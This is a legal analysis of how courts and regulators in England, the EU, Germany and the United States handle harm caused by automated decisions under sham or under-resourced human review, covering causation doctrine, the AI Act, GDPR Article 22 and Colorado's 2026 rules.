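English courts sometimes accept less than but-for proof. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust, only some of which his employer could have prevented. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the preventable dust had made a material contribution to the disease. The Privy Council applied the same reasoning to a hospital in *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), where a delayed scan and operation allowed sepsis to progress and damage the patient's heart and lungs.

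This approach suits harm that accumulates. If software classes a deteriorating patient as stable and overworked staff take two days to correct the error, each hour may add to the injury. The approach is of little help to someone who suffered a single wrong refusal, because an operator would either have reversed it or not.

It also does not help where the breach is only one of several possible causes. In *Wilsher*, the case of the premature baby and the misplaced catheter, excess oxygen could have caused the blindness, but so could other conditions the baby had. Lord Hoffmann recalled in *Gregg* that the House of Lords in *Wilsher* had refused to treat an increased risk as proof of causation. American courts often ask whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but most also require but-for causation, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the harm.

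### Compensation for a lost chance

Another solution is to treat the chance of a better outcome as valuable in itself. Malcolm Gregg's doctor negligently told him that a cancerous lump was harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months and reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42 to 25 per cent. Since he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, he could not satisfy the but-for test. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that Gregg's illness had a definite cause even if medicine could not identify it, and that the law deals with such ignorance through the burden of proof. He thought that only Parliament should make a change with such large consequences for insurers and the National Health Service. Lord Nicholls, dissenting, objected that a doctor's duty would be "hollow" towards any patient whose chances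 were below 50 per cent.

By contrast, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed damages for a lost chance of survival in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). A doctor had failed for about three years to order tests on a patient who was developing stomach cancer. The jury put the patient's chance of survival when the negligence began at 37.5 per cent and the full damages for his death at $875,000. It awarded the product of the two, $328,125, and the court upheld the method. The court pointed out that under the old rule a family recovers everything if the patient's chance was 51 per cent but nothing if it was 49 per cent. Under *Loss of Chance*, a model instruction for Massachusetts juries, jurors consider the lost chance only if they find that the negligence did not cause the death or injury itself.

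The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court noted that a growing majority of the American states that had considered the loss-of-chance doctrine had accepted it in medical malpractice cases, and it limited its own decision to those cases. Canada's Supreme Court rejected such a claim in 1991, as did Australia's High Court in 2010. French courts award damages for lost chances much more widely.

When an overloaded reviewer misses a tumour, it is uncertain both whether a proper review would have found it and whether treatment would then have worked. The doctrine plainly addresses the second uncertainty. Even in Massachusetts, though, it is less clear that a patient could recover if a proper reviewer would have had only a 30 per cent chance of seeing the tumour, because the claimant must still prove that the negligence reduced the chance of survival.

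English law more readily compensates the loss of a financial chance when that chance depends on an independent person's decision. Lord Nicholls gave the example of an employee whose former employer carelessly wrote an inaccurate reference. The employee need only show the loss of a reasonable chance of getting the new job, and the court then values that chance. The same approach could apply to a screening company whose sham review wrongly marks an applicant as dishonest, because someone else makes the hiring decision. The applicant would still have to prove that the company's own reviewer would probably have caught the mistake.

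The position is less clear when the deployer is itself the employer doing the hiring. Lord Hoffmann's rule would require the applicant to prove that she would probably have got the job. Yet in *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), the leading case on lost chances, an actress recovered damages for missing the final stage of a contest in which the defendant himself was to choose the winners. Stevens (2005), in a note on *Gregg v Scott* sent to a legal mailing list on the day of the decision, was sceptical of treating human choices differently from physical facts. He also noted Baroness Hale's point that losing an economic chance is itself an economic loss, whereas losing the chance to avoid an injury is not itself a physical injury.

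### Shifting the burden of proof

Courts can also make the defendant prove that its breach did not cause the harm. The California Supreme Court did so in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a man and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign required in a lifeguard's absence. Nobody saw what happened. The court noted that a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer, so the motel's breach had also deprived the family of evidence. It therefore required the motel to disprove causation. An absent reviewer is closely analogous, particularly where a proper review would have left a written record.

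The same court was less receptive in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), where a delivery worker attacked by several men at an apartment complex alleged that its owners had provided too little security. A narrow majority required her to prove that more guards would probably have prevented the attack, and she could not. A deployer accused of employing too few reviewers would cite *Saelzler*, while a claimant whose file nobody reviewed would cite *Haft*.

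English law allows a narrow exception. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had contracted mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, and could not tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease. The House of Lords let them succeed by showing that each employer had increased the risk. Lord Hoffmann stressed in *Gregg* that the House of Lords had defined this exception restrictively, and it does not obviously cover software errors.

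German law goes further. Section 831 of the Civil Code reverses the burden of proof, and section 630h presumes causation in medical treatment where the person giving the treatment was not qualified for it, or where a gross error was of a kind that could cause the injury. The presumption about qualifications fits an untrained operator well, provided that checking the software counts as part of the treatment.

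The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output. Mayrhofer points out that this wording did not fit an operator who carelessly accepted an output, because the carelessness came afterwards. It could have fitted an organisation that failed to inform the operator, since that failure usually comes before the output, but the directive appeared to exclude human decisions, and this might still have ruled out the presumption. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, contains presumptions of defect and causation for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These help people who sue over a defective product, but not those who allege that a deployer under-resourced its review.

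### Purely financial loss and public bodies

Even a claimant who proves causation will fail if negligence law does not protect the interest they lost. Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Common-law courts usually allow negligence claims for it only in special circumstances, such as where the defendant assumed responsibility for the claimant's finances. Judges fear that one mistake could otherwise expose a defendant to claims of unlimited number and amount. This limit excludes many claims over wrongful refusals of loans, jobs and benefits before the court hears anything about the reviewers.

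In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), a homeowner alleged that his bank had carelessly reviewed his applications to modify a loan and that he lost his house as a result. The California Supreme Court held that the bank owed him no duty in negligence to process, review and respond to the applications carefully. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act bars most negligence claims over errors in credit reports unless the defendant acted with malice or intent to injure, but consumers can bring statutory claims under the Act.

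Germany's main provision on fault-based liability, section 823(1) of the Civil Code, protects interests such as life, health and property but does not cover purely financial loss. Claimants can be better placed against the state, which can be liable for purely financial loss when an official breaches a duty. They may lose that claim if they were at fault for not using an available appeal.

A person wrongly refused a benefit in England faces a more basic obstacle, because the officer who refused it may owe them no duty of care. In *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), an officer refused a man unemployment benefit and an appeal tribunal later restored it. The Court of Appeal struck out his negligence claim, holding that the officer owed him no duty of care and that the statutory appeal was his remedy. An appeal may repay the benefit but not necessarily compensate for the debts or eviction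 that followed the refusal.

American public bodies also have immunities. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims arising from policy judgements or misrepresentation, and many states have comparable exceptions or limit damages. The policy exception does not protect an official who ignores a mandatory procedure, because the procedure leaves no policy choice to make. If a refusal causes bodily harm, as when necessary home care is withdrawn, the claim also avoids the objection that the loss is purely financial. Most other people who lose only money will need one of the statutory or public-law routes.

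### The operator who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term refers to the crumple zone of a car, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the human. Elish's examples include the control-room staff at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The legal scholar Melanie Fink's term "liability sponge" describes a similar danger, that an overseer takes on liability that belongs elsewhere. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

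In civil law, the party that pays may not be the one blamed. Because of vicarious liability, a finding against the operator normally helps the injured person get paid. It may also suit the deployer, because the judgment then describes one employee's lapse and leaves the whole department's staffing unexamined. So both sides can have a reason to blame the operator, who is often not a party to the case.

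Comparative fault, which divides responsibility among those at fault, makes little difference while the operator is an employee. If a jury assigns 30 per cent of the fault to the operator and 70 per cent to management, the employer is still liable for both shares. The division matters more when an outside contractor supplies the operator, because in some American states each defendant pays only its own share, and a claimant may be unable to collect a small contractor's share.

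An employer may also try to recover its payment from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver injured a colleague, though British insurers later agreed not to pursue such claims in ordinary cases. German labour courts protect employees more directly. Employees there pay nothing for slight negligence and share the cost with their employer in more serious cases.

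A deployer might argue instead that the operator's inattention broke the chain of causation, but this argument is weak where the inattention was foreseeable. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a house unlocked and a thief walked in. The decorator was liable because theft was what he should have guarded against. New York's highest court reasoned similarly in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), where a driver who had failed to take his epilepsy medication crashed into a poorly protected roadworks site. A careless driver was not an extraordinary event that would excuse the contractor for failing to put up a barrier.

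If a deployer gives someone hundreds of nearly identical approvals to check each day, lapses of attention are among the risks that make the arrangement careless. The deployer has a stronger argument for blaming the operator where an operator with a manageable workload deliberately falsified the reviews, although a deployer that set impossible quotas might have expected falsification too. A claimant who shows that fatigue was foreseeable must still prove but-for causation, which means proving that a rested operator would have caught the error.

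### Bauer's model of promised oversight

A contract can remove the need for that proof. If a supplier of AI-assisted work promises a fixed payment whenever a job fails, the client does not have to show what a proper review would have found. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) models how large a payment courts will enforce when its purpose is to guarantee that skilled people can still step in. The "penalty" in the model is a contractual payment, not a regulator's fine or damages for negligence.

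Clients in the model cannot see whether a supplier has kept such people. A supplier that has can demonstrate it by pledging a sum that a supplier without them would not risk. Because a client cannot always prove a failure, the sum has to exceed the client's loss. The required multiple of that loss is

1 / (θ₀(1 − s)),

where θ₀ is the basic probability of proving a failure and s measures how far the producer and the checker share the errors of the same underlying AI model. If θ₀ is 0.85 and s is 0.4, for instance, the payment must be about 1.96 times the loss. The supplier must also have the money or insurance to pay it.

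The legal part of the model starts from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), under which a payment for breach is an unenforceable penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that contracts always specify the largest multiple the law might allow. Courts enforce it in full if they recognise human fallback as a legitimate interest, and otherwise award ordinary compensation. They recognise that interest only where a pledge, at the value the market expects courts to give it, would really distinguish suppliers with capable staff. The expected multiple m then determines its own next value:

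m′ = 1 + λF(m).

Here λ is the largest premium over ordinary compensation that the law permits, and F(m) is the share of cases in which a pledge worth m times the loss would work.

Ordinary compensation, m = 1, is always stable. A payment that only covers the loss cannot make the distinction when proof is uncertain, so courts see no interest to protect and the expected multiple never rises. If λ exceeds about 1.95, a second stable outcome with larger payments appears. Bauer sets λ at 3 for England, which gives stable outcomes at m = 1 and m = 4 and a tipping point at m = 1.77. For the United States and Austria, only ordinary compensation is stable. In the model, a temporary loss of insurance can also do lasting damage. If suppliers can pay only 1.5 times the loss for three periods, expectations in the English version fall below the tipping point and then sink to ordinary compensation even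 after cover returns. A one-period interruption does no permanent harm. Random changes in drafting practice could eventually reverse the collapse, but this may take an extremely long time. Suppliers could avoid the trap by redrafting the payment as a price adjustment, so the trap never costs more than the redrafting.

The results follow from the assumptions, and a computer has checked part of the mathematics, but the assumptions about courts are doubtful. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, knows of no judgment that recognises preserved human capability as a legitimate interest, and accepts that a ruling against it would make the English result the same as the American one. The parameters are calibrated, and the English premium comes from litigation over a loan whose default interest was four times the normal rate. The tipping point also depends on courts enforcing the maximum payment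 in full, and would disappear if they enforced only the multiple that the market expected.

Such a clause would mainly protect the business that bought the service. If the promised review failed, a hospital could collect from its supplier, but an injured patient who was not a party to the contract would usually still have to prove causation in negligence.

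## European and British rules on who may oversee a system and with what resources

A negligence claimant has to persuade a court, mostly by analogy, that a careful deployer would have given its operators more training, time or authority. Legislation can supply part of that argument. The EU's AI Act lists what certain deployers must give the people who oversee their systems, and data protection law in the EU and the United Kingdom treats a decision differently if no human was meaningfully involved. But the AI Act's list does not bind deployers until December 2027, and claimants must still prove under either body of law that a breach caused a loss.

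### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between two organisations. Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Bauer's summary of Article 14(4), those people should be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, guard against automation bias, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and shut the system down. The developer must make this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", so it can argue about how much a particular system needs. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, lending, education and public benefits, as well as AI that keeps regulated products such as medical devices safe.

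Article 26(2), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence is the general ability to judge the kind of decision at issue, which a radiologist has before ever seeing the software. Training prepares the person for the particular system, and guidance from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises that relying on the instructions for use is not enough. Authority is the power to change the result in practice, which some Polish counsellors lacked because their managers forbade overrides that the software allowed.

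A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, under the provisions reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum is the lower of the two figures. Each member state decides how far to fine its own public authorities, so a job centre might pay nothing. The Act gives the affected person no right to compensation.

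Some deployers must also describe their human oversight in writing before they first use a high-risk system. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, this duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. They must send the results to a regulator. A claimant who obtained the document could compare the oversight it describes with what operators did.

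Adding a nominal reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Act exempts some systems that do not materially influence a decision, but Bauer reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system does not qualify if its reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output. Simple software may fall outside the Act altogether. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) quotes the definition of an AI system, which requires that it "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. The Polish tool added up points that its makers had assigned to each answer, so it might have fallen outside the Act even though it decided what help hundreds of thousands of people could get.

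### Whether "support" includes time

Article 26(2) does not mention time, so a deployer could claim to comply by giving well-trained staff full authority but only 20 seconds per file. It could argue that the legislators listed competence, training and authority and could easily have added time, and that the "support" the article also requires ordinarily means technical or managerial help. It could also cite Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities".

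This reading is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the article. The support has to be whatever is "necessary" for oversight, and Article 14(4) says overseers should be able to interpret an output correctly and decide to disregard it. Nobody can do either without time to read the file. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures" that the developer has indicated. A deployer can therefore choose between hiring more operators and sending each of them fewer cases, but it cannot organise its resources in a way that makes the measures fail. Support probably includes enough time to do the job, although no court has ruled on the point.

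The EU AI Act sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision. A developer could set one, such as ten minutes for each refusal, in the instructions for use, which Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow. But a developer that sells its product as a way to save labour has little reason to do so. A technical standard could also set a minimum, but Nannini and colleagues report that the European standard covering human oversight was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

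### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but did not rewrite them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they form part of a regulated product. Legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

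Many existing systems will have longer to comply, and some may never have to. If a system is already on the market when the duties start, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The Omnibus's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A lender that buys an established scoring product in 2028 might therefore never have to comply with Article 26, provided that the developer doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

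The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, on "AI literacy", which has applied since February 2025 to deployers of every kind of AI system. It originally required deployers to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge. Now they need only "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of factors such as employees' experience and the people on whom deployers will use the system. Under the new text, they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of literacy. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the duty extends to contractors, so a deployer cannot avoid it by outsourcing the review.

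A claimant can use the new Article 4 against a deployer that trained nobody, but will rarely be able to use it to show that a particular operator knew too little. Article 26 still requires the "necessary" training for people who oversee high-risk systems, but until December 2027 the AI Act has no enforceable rule that an operator must be able to do the job.

### Human involvement under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to any software that processes personal data, including simple points systems. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand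 human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover, more than the maximum under Article 26 of the AI Act.

European data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions state that a decision can still count as "solely" automated under Article 22 when a person has clicked to approve it. Otherwise, deployers could easily avoid the article. In 2019 the ICO (the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator) summarised the test it shared with those authorities. Reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They must weigh it up and interpret it, and have the "authority and competence" to go against it.

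This test covers authority expressly and training through the word "competence", but time only by implication. The Dutch data protection authority was more direct in its March 2025 consultation guidance on meaningful human intervention, warning that intervention must not be merely symbolic and that time pressure on an employee or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance does not bind courts, but a 2026 fine against Uber and an Amsterdam judgment show that regulators and judges are willing to scrutinise claims of human review.

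The EU's Court of Justice also extended Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was concerned that applicants would otherwise face a gap in legal protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision and the bank could not explain how the agency had arrived at the score.

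A company that sells scores can therefore come under Article 22 even if its customers employ people to make the final decision. Claimants will also want to use the ruling against a deployer that runs its own scoring tool, by arguing that a score staff almost always follow is the real decision. That argument is reasonable but goes beyond the facts of the case, which involved two separate organisations. The Court also did not quantify "draws strongly", and a high rate of agreement, like Poland's low override rate, cannot by itself establish that a decision draws strongly on a score.

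### The British rules since February 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and is not retroactive, so the old rules still govern earlier decisions.

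Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. For other significant decisions, Article 22C permits full automation but requires the organisation to inform the person, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. The Data Protection Act 2018 applies the same definition to law enforcement under the heading *Automated individual decision-making*.

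The ICO set out its current test in draft guidance issued for consultation on 31 March 2026. Under ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks; and
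- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person must do this for every decision. The ICO regards occasional spot checks as insufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This is stricter than the American law of undertakings, under which a deployer that promised only spot checks would owe nothing more. The ICO also expects organisations to record how the human was involved. Time is not on this list either, but an operator with a few seconds per file cannot consider the relevant factors.

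Most of the employers the ICO engaged with in its work on recruitment thought that their software merely supported decisions, because managers looked at the scores and chose the candidates. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence that many of these decisions were in practice solely automated. One case study describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A deployer therefore cannot rely on its training materials if the volume of work leads staff to ignore them, and a single recruitment round can contain both human and automated decisions.

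British law does not prohibit sham oversight as such. The ICO tells employers that they can either make the human involvement meaningful or accept that the decision is automated and provide the safeguards. Employers that break the law typically do neither. They believe, or claim, that a human decides, so they never tell applicants that they can contest an automated result. The breach is this failure to tell applicants, which can be easier to prove than careless review because it depends only on whether the employer provided the safeguards.

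### Public officials who merely sign

Article 22C does not apply to a decision when a public official's involvement is meaningful, even if only barely. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that an older rule of English public law applies instead. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1976), a newly elected council decided to keep its grammar schools, and the minister ordered it to carry out the previous council's plan to replace them with comprehensives. He doubted that the council could select pupils in time, since teachers had threatened not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection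 without the teachers.

Huq argues that an authority relying on an AI recommendation should inquire into the tool as well as the facts of the case. The more heavily it relies on the recommendation, the more it needs to know whether the system is reliable and suitable for the purpose. On this argument, Poland's ministry would have been vulnerable because it had no study showing that its profiling tool worked. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision-making* similarly warns English councils that they may struggle to defend a decision if they cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the main inputs.

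Courts leave authorities a good deal of freedom in deciding what to investigate, which makes their inquiries hard to challenge. *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about where to rebury Richard III, established that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. Huq cites the administrative lawyer Paul Craig, who doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because information about a system's reliability may become so central that a decision made without it is irrational.

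Huq's argument is the more practical one for a claimant because it does not ask a court to change the law. It works better against sham oversight where the authority never tested its software, since that authority has failed to inform itself, whoever signed the decision. An authority that tested its software thoroughly but gave officials 20 seconds per case has a stronger defence, at least where the missing facts were not obviously important to the individual. The claimant may then do better to argue that the official gave up a statutory discretion.

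### Compensation under Article 82

Article 82 of the GDPR provides a right to compensation. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove an infringement, damage and a causal link between them, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. The United Kingdom has kept the same right, and in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) the English Court of Appeal also declined to impose a threshold of seriousness.

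This claim avoids two of the main obstacles in negligence. The claimant need not establish a common-law duty of care, and material damage includes purely financial loss, such as the extra interest on a more expensive loan. The organisation is presumed to be at fault and is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible.

The Court of Justice later limited that defence in *juris* (2024). A legal publisher had kept sending marketing to a lawyer who had objected to it, and it blamed an employee for not following instructions. The Court held that an organisation cannot escape liability under the GDPR merely by pointing to a failure by someone acting under its authority. The same rule would apply to a deployer that blames its operator for approving decisions without reading the files. This matters most where the deployer had arranged the work so that nobody could read them.

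Causation remains difficult to prove. If a bank's automated system unlawfully refuses a loan, the applicant must still show what the outcome of a lawful process would have been, and the bank may reply that a careful human would also have refused. Distress is easier to link to the infringement, particularly when the applicant spent months trying to find someone who could explain the refusal, but awards for distress alone tend to be small. Article 82 is meant to compensate, not to punish, so courts do not increase these awards on the ground that the deployer knew its review was a sham.

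### Using a breach to support other claims

The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 82 of the GDPR, so a person harmed by a breach of Article 26 of the Act needs a claim under national law. The most promising is in Germany, where section 823(2) of the Civil Code makes a person liable for culpably breaching a statute intended to protect others. Unlike section 823(1), it can cover purely financial loss if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm.

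It is unsettled whether Article 26(2) of the AI Act counts as a protective law under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, and no one can breach it until it applies. The diesel emissions litigation gives claimants some encouragement. German courts had held that EU vehicle approval rules did not protect the financial interests of individual car buyers. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the rules did protect individual buyers. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then allowed buyers to claim under section 823(2), generally for between 5 and 15 per cent of the purchase price, even where the manufacturer was only negligent. The AI Act expressly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so the case for individual protection looks at least as strong. It looks weaker for someone who has lost only money and whose health, safety and fundamental rights were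 not affected.

The vagueness of the duty is another difficulty. German courts may infer fault from the breach of a protective statute if the statute prescribes the required conduct precisely. A duty to provide "necessary" training and support is less precise than a speed limit, and Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to decide how to organise the work. A claimant may therefore have to prove much the same facts as in an ordinary claim of organisational fault.

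The AI Act is not domestic law in England. The House of Lords explained in *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995) that a person can sue for breach of statutory duty only if Parliament imposed the duty to protect a limited class of people and intended them to be able to sue. Courts are reluctant to find that intention where the statute provides another means of enforcement. A claimant relying on Articles 22A to 22D need not pass this test, because the legislation provides its own right to compensation. The *Tameside* duty does not support an action for breach of statutory duty, since a breach of public law is not by itself a ground for damages.

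In both countries a claimant can also use the rules as evidence of carelessness in a negligence claim. A deployer would struggle to argue that the danger of an untrained reviewer was unforeseeable when legislators and regulators have publicly described it. The ICO's criteria are also evidence of what organisations can practicably do. Claimants can use the rules this way even before Article 26 applies, but a deployer would reply that it was reasonable to wait, because legislators postponed the duty for lack of the necessary standards. This argument is stronger for elaborate technical controls than for letting staff overrule a score. Evidence of carelessness also does not create a duty of care, so a claim for financial loss that negligence law otherwise excludes would still fail.

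### What the liability directives leave uncovered

The European Commission dropped the proposed AI Liability Directive from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer notes that the directive has no successor. Member states must write the new Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date.

The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without proof of fault. Importers and some other suppliers can also be liable. An organisation that only uses a system is not liable under the directive, however badly it resources its operators, unless it built the system or substantially modified it outside the original manufacturer's control. Changing the staffing of a review team would not normally count as modifying the product.

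The directive also limits claims to death, injury including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover a wrongful refusal of a job or loan that causes only financial loss, so it helps a patient injured by diagnostic software much more than it would have helped the unemployed in Poland.

Even so, the directive affects disputes about oversight. Inadequate instructions can make a product defective, so a patient might argue that the developer designed the system to depend on a human check without explaining how to do it. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the hospital's sham review contributed to the injury, though it may be able to recover a share from the hospital afterwards. An injured person therefore has a solvent defendant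 and does not need to prove what a properly resourced operator would have noticed.

The directive does not apply in England. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and less ability to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. That will often be the developer when the model is faulty, but almost always the deployer when the problem is a reviewer's caseload.

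## American state rules that make the deployer show a human decided

In most of the claims described so far, the injured person must prove that the review was inadequate, although the deployer holds nearly all the evidence. Colorado rules due to take effect on 1 January 2027 partly reverse that burden. They presume that a score influenced a decision if the person making the decision saw it, unless the deployer proves otherwise. That proof can include evidence that the person had enough time, a factor that is only implicit in the EU AI Act and the ICO's list.

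### What the Colorado Act covers

Colorado's first AI statute, passed in 2024, would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement centred on transparency and disclosure (Byte Back, 2026). According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, the new Act omits the duty of reasonable care and does not require risk-management programmes or impact assessments.

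Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to software that processes personal data and "materially influences" a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The Act does not cover clerical uses or tools that only organise information for someone to read.

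A deployer of a covered system must tell people that it uses the system. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the part the system played and explain how to request a human review. It must also keep records for at least three years to show that it complied.

Under the Act, software may make the original decision alone, such as rejecting a tenant, if the deployer gives the notices and offers the review. But these duties apply only if the software materially influenced the decision, so a deployer has a reason to claim that a member of staff really decided.

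### When the decision-maker has seen the score

The Colorado Attorney General adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that make this claim harder to sustain. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. The rules presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or makes a recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. To rebut the presumption, the deployer can offer evidence that whoever made the decision:

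- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct their own review;
- had expertise in the subject; and
- reached a decision that was inconsistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. In a variant, the manager hires the top person on a ranked list without looking at anything else, and the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

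Both managers might hire the same person. They differ in the work they did and in whether the employer can prove it, so a conscientious manager who kept no interview notes could leave the employer in difficulty. The first manager can also agree with the software, which suggests that a decision inconsistent with the output is helpful evidence but not essential. It may not be very strong evidence either, because a manager who passes over the first name on the list and hires the second has departed from the ranking while still relying on it heavily.

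In the earlier August draft, the presumption arose only if the output was consistent with the final outcome, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the deployer must prove any departure from the output. An employer that wants to rely on its managers' independence therefore needs a record of when they disagreed with the software.

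A human decision is harder to show when software shortlists applicants. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, published in draft in August, describes an employer that uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The draft treats the other 77 as entitled to information about the system. Careful interviews with the ten would not show that anyone considered the 77. To take those rejections outside the Act, the employer would have to show that someone with enough time had read the actual applications.

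If a deployer fails to rebut the presumption, the Act covers the decision, and the deployer can comply by giving the notices and offering a review. The failure is not itself a breach of the Act. A successful rebuttal does not show that the decision was careful or free of discrimination. The presumption therefore does not directly help a negligence claimant prove breach or causation, but it gives deployers a reason to record how much time and authority their staff had.

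### Human review after a refusal

Someone who receives an adverse decision from a covered system can ask for "meaningful human review", for which the Act sets a separate standard. The reviewer must be trained for the review, have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and consider the available relevant primary evidence without defaulting to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

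Staney reports that the adopted rules require the deployer to confirm a request for review within 10 days and complete the review, without AI assistance, within 45. A person who asks only for more information about the system should receive it within 15 days.

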